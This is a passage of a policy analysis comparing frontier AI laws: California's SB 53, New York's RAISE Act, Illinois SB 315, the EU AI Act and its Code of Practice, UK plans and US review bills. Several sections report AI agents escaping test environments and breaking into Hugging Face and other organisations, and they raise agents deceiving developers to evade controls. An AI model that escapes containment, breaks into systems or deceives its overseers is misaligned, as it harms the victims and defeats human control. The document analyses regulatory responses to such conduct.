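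The two criticisms also conflict, since one would extend the law to small models and the other would exempt many uses of large ones. Wiener complained about this conflict in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and added that he would have welcomed the governor's views while he could still amend the bill. Newsom's veto message does not mention the shutdown requirement, the audits or the injunctions, so it is hard to tell whether he would have signed a bill with the same duties but a different threshold.

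### What later drafters took from the veto

Newsom turned to a group of experts for new guardrails, and Li was the best known of them (Fortune, 2024). Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Senator Scott Wiener drew on for his next bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety tests and protocols that large developers had already promised. Newsom signed it in 2025.

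SB 53 still selects models by training compute, regardless of where a company deploys them, although the veto message had recommended a different approach. Wiener left out SB 1047's bar on release and its shutdown requirement. Newsom evidently accepted a crude threshold when the consequence was disclosure. The practical lesson for drafters was to weaken the requirements a law places on models more than to refine how it selects them.

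Anthropic had drawn a different lesson before the veto, blaming much of the opposition on burdens that had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as the pricing rules, which the bill's supporters had been slow to remove. In July it had proposed that the state be able to act before any harm occurred only in cases such as imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, since its emergency orders would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

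## State laws that require disclosure and audits

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. All three laws require the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. The bill that New York's legislature first passed also banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, but the governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to a rewrite that removed the ban.

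### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

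A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal use. But the Act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a company that honestly described weak tests and weak safeguards would apparently comply.

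Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new model, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

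Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as some did in the summer of 2026, the break-in might therefore not be reportable in California if nobody was hurt. It would be reportable if the damage reached the catastrophic level, or if the agent had deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

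Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but they face no fine under the Act if they don't. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical incidents. SB 1047 would have protected a broader group of employees.

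### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the governor's changes

The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. Its text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Before deploying a model, they had to publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records and put appropriate safeguards in place. They could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model committed by itself.

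As in SB 1047, the bar also applied to most of the developer's own uses of the model. The state's attorney general could have challenged the developer's judgment of the risk in court and sought an injunction and a fine of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a repeat violation.

The version that passed had already dropped some provisions from an earlier New York State Senate print. These would have required annual independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and required a company about to become a large developer to adopt a safety protocol before training the model that would qualify it as one.

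Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly all of the bill. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, using what are called chapter amendments. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her amendments as a complete rewrite and reports that the talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won some changes. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amended Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

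The replacement text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) as S. 8828, copies most of California's SB 53 word for word. It drops the ban on risky deployment and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction, and it cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent. The old text counted the theft of a model as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. The new text uses California's narrower definition.

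The amended Act is stricter in a few respects. It lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it also drops wording that required a harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information later without a new statute. These provisions mostly affect what the state learns about a model, while the provisions that were removed could have kept a model off the market.

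### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the act closely follows California's.

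The Illinois Act's main addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. It also sets rules on the auditor's access to the company and on publishing the results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but only the whistleblower rules and a disclosure requirement apply from then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties start a year later.

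| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Replaced in March 2026 | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on frontier training compute | Same as California | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
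| Bar on releasing a dangerous model | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

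The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), the revenue test comes from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), and the penalties come from *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by the vendor Carahsoft.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. This seems right for the required documents, since a company can publish the same framework everywhere. For the same reason, most developers will probably work to the 72-hour deadline, and the audit Illinois requires will probably serve as a national one.

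Annual audits are slow for an industry that releases models every few months. If an auditor finishes in January and the company releases a new model in February, the next audit may come almost a year after the release. The auditor could still find that the company had ignored its own framework, which outsiders would struggle to discover from published summaries.

### California's rules for auditors

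Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and a registry for auditors. They regulate those who evaluate or audit AI companies, but neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an evaluator or auditor.

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Act expressly does not require developers to use one as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The main incentive to use one is that an audit to the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

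AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the rules on auditor independence were loosened during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, though it also includes a general rule against conflicts of interest. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

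Auditors' independence is harder to secure for frontier AI than in accounting, because a thorough examination of a model needs the developer's cooperation and a lot of computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and ran its analysis with a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. SB 813 allows payment at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result, and requires the agency to consider whether a verifier has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. The agency will have to decide whether free credits on that scale amount to dependence.

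### Whether a state can halt training or release

None of these laws expressly lets an official suspend a model on safety grounds. California and New York provide for fines, and LegiScan's summary of the Illinois act lists only civil penalties. SB 53 mentions injunctions, but they protect employees from retaliation.

New York's amended Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the new office's costs. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, plus anything else the office asks for. This is the closest the Act comes to a licence, but the office has no power to reject a complete statement on the ground that the model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a developer with $500 million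 in revenue could easily afford.

An attorney general might still try to stop a release under older laws. The California and New York acts both preserve remedies available under other laws, and both states have general business statutes that let the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful conduct. The case would be strongest if a company had plainly broken one of the new duties, such as by releasing a model without the required report. Even then, the company could probably end the injunction by publishing the report.

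### The legal force of a promise to stop

The state laws could still slow a developer indirectly by holding it to its own promises. Several companies have said in their safety policies that they would hold back a model that reached a certain level of risk. SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York's amended Act has the same rule. Including a promise to stop in the framework therefore makes it enforceable, which a promise in a blog post usually isn't.

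A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. Suppose a framework commits a company to stop training any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until its security meets a stated standard. In early March, tests show that a half-trained model can do this. If the company keeps training, it has violated its framework, and California can seek up to $1 million. If it instead amends the framework on 10 March to let training continue, it has until 9 April to publish the new version and its reasons, and can keep training in the meantime. A court might decide that the old commitment was already binding when the test results came in, but the Act doesn't address this.

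Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53, which had been in force for almost two months, did not forbid the change.

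The Act may not have covered the pledge. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the scaling policy as voluntary, so breaking a promise in that policy would not count as breaking the framework. The company would still be liable for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

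The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to stop at a precise risk level can be penalized for carrying on, whereas a commitment only to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to violate. The size of the fine limits this effect, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Paying it would cost a company far less than delaying its main product by several months.

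The duty to explain a change has some value. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within a month, and employees who manage these risks in California can report a breach to the Attorney General without losing their jobs. The laws would do more to keep developers to their commitments if a weaker framework took effect only some months after publication, but neither California nor New York requires such a delay.

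### Enforcement and compliance so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to be tested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this and argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute was over the wording of a framework that OpenAI had written itself, which makes such cases hard for a state to win.

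Outsiders can check whether a company has published its framework and transparency reports, but California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish annual reports on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised totals, so readers will learn roughly how many incidents the state reviewed but not which companies had them.

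## The European Union's AI Act and the United Kingdom's unwritten bill

The EU's AI Act comes closer to SB 1047 than any US law now in force. The developer of a very capable model must assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to tell the developer to take the model off the European market. But the Act does not make developers wait for approval before release, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that is still in training or testing. The UK government has promised a law on the most powerful models since 2024 but has not published a bill.

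### Systemic-risk models and the duties of their providers

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act ties to the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model usually enters this class by crossing the 10^25 compute threshold. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

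Article 52 requires a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the company learns that it will. The notice will therefore often be due before training ends. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as a duty to notify when developing such a model. The company can keep training after it sends the notice. If it argues that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission can reject the argument.

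Article 55 sets four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. The duty to assess and mitigate risks is the broadest, because it covers those from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model (RGPD's reprint, *Article 55*). The Act doesn't specify how far the provider must reduce these risks.

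These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's basic duties, but not from the systemic-risk rules.

### How the Code of Practice decides whether a developer may proceed

Independent experts finished writing a Code of Practice for the European Commission in July 2025. It fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open, and the Commission calls it a voluntary tool that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) contains the closest thing to a pause in European rules.

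A company that signs must write a safety framework, much like the frontier AI frameworks that California requires. For each systemic risk the company has identified, the framework normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework also sets out the safeguards each tier requires, and it must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

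The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or someone gets around its safeguards. Suppose a company sets the threshold for a tier at 50% on a test of laboratory skills useful for making a dangerous virus, with a margin of 10 percentage points. A model that scores 43% would count as having reached the tier and would need its safeguards. The company chooses the test, the threshold and the margin, but must justify these choices in its framework.

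Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must make them acceptable before proceeding. That can mean withholding the model, restricting who may use it or withdrawing it from sale. The company must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The stop has no maximum length and ends when the company finds that the risks are acceptable.

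SB 1047 had a similar prohibition, but only on releasing or using a finished model, while Measure 4.2 also covers development. In practice, Measure 4.2 is much less likely to stop a training run than a release. The Code of Practice requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. During training, the company only has to run lighter tests at trigger points it selects, such as a certain amount of compute. A company that chose few trigger points might finish training before it learned that the risk was unacceptable.

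The developer makes the decision, as it would have at first under SB 1047, but must defend it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before release, it must write a report that justifies its finding in detail and explains who influenced the decision and what conditions would make the finding no longer hold. The report must also describe how the developer has used the model to develop other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of AI. This gives European officials some view of recursive self-improvement inside a company, though they have no right to approve the plans.

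Most of this need not take long. A new signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If it notifies on 1 March and plans to release on 1 June, the framework is due by 29 March and the release date doesn't change. If it plans to release on 22 March, the framework is due by 8 March. The rule could delay a company that has left its framework until the last moment, but only by about two weeks. A company that already has a framework would not face the same wait.

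Testing is the harder work, but the leading developers do it anyway under their own policies. A long delay would follow only if a developer's tests revealed a risk it could not quickly reduce.

A company can also change its framework. It must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version. California allows 30 days to publish a change. The Code requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", so a company that deleted a promise to stop would have to explain why the weaker version still met that standard. This is a firmer check than California's, but it depends on the AI Office being willing to argue about what the state of the art is.

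### Who signed the Code and who refused

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, which it supported. It said other parts of the Act and the Code, including the copyright rules, were harmful to innovation.

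Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Measure 4.2 does go further than Article 55, which requires companies to assess and mitigate risks but doesn't expressly forbid them to proceed. But a company that can't reduce a serious risk any other way has little choice but to hold the model back, so the two may lead to the same result. Meta had also accepted a very similar rule, without a regulator to enforce it, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. It was one of 16 companies that promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

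Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't exempt it from the Act, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either. If a signatory proceeded with a model whose risks it had found unacceptable, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55, though the company's own finding would make that much easier.

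### The stages at which the Commission could stop a model

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission opens a case that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

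The AI Act's *Article 93* allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request safety measures, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The withdrawal power has no such condition, so the Commission could apparently use it without first evaluating the model. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider beforehand, and if the provider offers to fix it, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

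A provider that ignores such a request from the Commission faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Article 93 sets no maximum period for a withdrawal, so a withdrawal could last until the Commission was satisfied, unlike an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

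A withdrawal would also apply only in Europe. A company that runs its model on its own servers could block European customers within hours and keep selling everywhere else. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, a withdrawal would not reach copies that others had already downloaded. For open models, the developer's decision before release therefore matters more than any later order from the Commission.

Officials have presented penalties and market interventions as a last resort. When the AI Office opened in February 2024, the senior Commission official Roberto Viola called them "extreme scenarios", as quoted in CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*.

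#### Training and testing

The Commission has a much weaker case for stopping a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. Withdrawal and recall only make sense for a model that is on the market. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before that point from the whole Act.

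This appears to conflict with Article 55, which covers risks from development. One reading is that a company must deal with risks that arose during development, but only once it puts the model on the market. Another is that Article 55 applies to the continued development of a model already on sale. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines support the second reading, because they treat everything the developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's life. A company that sells one version and then trains it further would therefore have trouble claiming that the new work is pre-market research.

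A provider that builds a model from a completely new training run may have to notify the Commission, but no provision of the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to halt the run. The Commission might be able to affect the new model indirectly by requesting safety measures for the provider's existing models, such as tighter limits on using them to write the new model's code. Nobody has tested whether the Act allows this, and a provider would probably challenge such a request in court.

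#### Internal use

The Act's preamble would exempt a model that a company developed and used only for internal processes, provided those processes were not essential to a product or service for others and did not affect people's rights. But under the same passage, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that are never released publicly.

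The argument is strongest when a company uses an unreleased model to run a service that Europeans pay for, such as filtering requests to a public chatbot. It is weaker when staff use the model to design experiments for its successor, which looks more like research. Measure 4.2 of the Code does cover use, so a signatory has less room to argue than a non-signatory such as Meta. However, the Code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

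### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models on the market. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The second set was about copyright and transparency, which have little to do with stopping a dangerous model.

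The summer's AI agent incidents tested the Act's reach. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

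The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She thought that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and a duty to report incidents doesn't help much in those cases.

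Virkkunen also told the reporters that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't specify who must do it, and the rules on outside evaluators are in the Code. This difference may not matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed the Code, but it would matter in a case against Meta, which has not.

The Commission received replies to its requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Earlier headlines about an EU "investigation" referred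 to those requests. As of early December, the Commission had not fined anyone or restricted any frontier model under these rules.

#### The dispute over the research exemption

Both sets of incidents happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the research exemption applies. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

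This is hard to reconcile with the text. Putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and a company whose agent escapes isn't supplying anything. The Commission has two better arguments. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover the models if they were already on sale in Europe when the companies tested them. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, though the companies would reply that they intended the test to be closed. Bloomberg reports another theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

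If the Commission won, the most useful remedy would probably be a binding promise to contain models better during tests. Withdrawing a model from sale would punish the company without fixing the problem, since staff could keep testing it in the same environment.

#### Staff and political pressure

The AI Office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Some of the new staff will have to work on matters unrelated to frontier risk, such as checking labels on AI-generated images.

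The office also faces pressure from both sides. President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission began asking questions quickly but has been slower to act on the answers.

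### Delays to the law and delays to AI

Much of the European argument about a "pause" has been about pausing the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The companies said that the rules were unclear and that they needed more time to prepare. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause.

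The Commission reversed its position on part of the request in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in late July 2026. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, whatever model they run on. The new dates below come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

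| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

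A company that sells software for screening job applicants therefore gained 16 more months to comply, while a frontier developer got no extra time on the systemic-risk rules. The official text of Article 93 as of 27 July 2026 also shows no amendment to the power to withdraw a model.

There is little evidence that the systemic-risk rules have delayed releases in Europe. The best-known delays involved other laws and came more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. In June 2024 Apple postponed its AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing Europe's unpredictable regulation while it was in dispute with privacy regulators over its training data. Companies may since have taken the AI Act into account when planning releases, but outsiders can rarely tell whether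 a delay was due to the Act or to a shortage of chips, translation work or caution about privacy law.

A general pause on frontier training would need new EU legislation. Only the Commission can formally propose it, though the European Parliament and the member states can ask it to. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after several company heads had called for slower development, the EU held that its rules already gave regulators the tools they needed. The legal experts in that article questioned how far the existing powers extend. If the research exemption protects a new training run, the EU would need to amend the Act to stop even a single dangerous run.

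### The United Kingdom's promised bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no AI bill.

That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the clearest description of the bill. It would make developers' voluntary agreements with the government, mainly on testing, legally binding, and give the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, more independence from ministers. He expected to legislate within about a year. Kyle did not propose a pause or licensing, and he left open whether a developer would have to wait for test results before releasing a model.

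The government then delayed the bill. In early 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and gave more priority to economic growth and to relations with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. By June 2025 ministers were planning a wider bill that also covered copyright, and expected it to take at least another year. Progress on what had been a short, technical bill now depended on the outcome of a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

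Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill on AI in 2023 and again in March 2025. The bill would create an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators, require many businesses to appoint an AI officer and make developers disclose their training data. It contains no power to halt a frontier model. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

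The campaign group ControlAI goes much further in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*, which would prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and require licences for the largest training runs. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a milder statement from the group. They warned that superintelligence would threaten national security and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but didn't ask for a ban. Their backing is therefore evidence more of frustration over the missing bill than of support for a 20-year halt.

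The incidents of summer 2026 brought new criticism. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate" and that even AI company staff felt unable to control the pace of change. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 nevertheless listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government doesn't have to accept a committee's recommendations, and a comprehensive bill would take longer to write and pass than the narrow one of 2024. Trying to broaden that bill had already delayed it.

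Without a statute, the AI Security Institute can test frontier models only if their developers agree. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or wait for test results, and it cannot block a release. This applies even to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If DeepMind releases a dangerous model, the European Commission can order it off the EU market, but no British authority has an equivalent power over frontier models.

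## US bills that require approval or review before release

No federal law requires an American developer to wait for government approval or review before releasing a model. Members of Congress have proposed such a requirement every year since 2023. The earliest proposals called for licensing. Most of the bills from 2025 and 2026 instead call for a review, which would let officials examine a model before its release but would not by itself give them the power to block it.

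### Licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It called for an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended a licensing agency for the most capable models in May, at a hearing Blumenthal chaired. The framework was an outline and set no deadline for the licensing body's decisions.

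The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a much more detailed model bill in April 2024. It would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems by level of concern, and required developers of the riskiest ones to get separate permits to train and release them. Makers of plainly harmless software, such as fraud detectors, could have used a short form to get an exemption. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

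That same month Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their own framework, which also required a licence before release. In December, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill and now described the process as a national security review. According to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, published by Senator King's office, the bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to ensure "pre-deployment evaluations similar to CFIUS" for models that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

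The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American companies. It has 45 days for a first review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. A review of an AI model on the same timetable could take three and a half months. The committee often approves deals with conditions, and an AI office working the same way might have let a developer release a model once it had fixed a particular safeguard.

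FedScoop reported that the office would also have issued a "take-home test" for developers to check their own systems for extreme risks. The sponsors hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced.

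### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with S. 2938, which covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The choice of department makes some sense because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and has classified facilities and supercomputers.

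The U.S. Senate text would require every covered developer to take part in the programme and give the Secretary of Energy any materials and information needed for it. These could include the model's code, its training data, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and details of how the company trained it. Because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, officials could ask about a model months before it existed.

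Under S. 2938, a developer that refused could not deploy the model, though this ban doesn't cover internal use. The developer would also face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whether or not it deployed anything. That daily minimum equals the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

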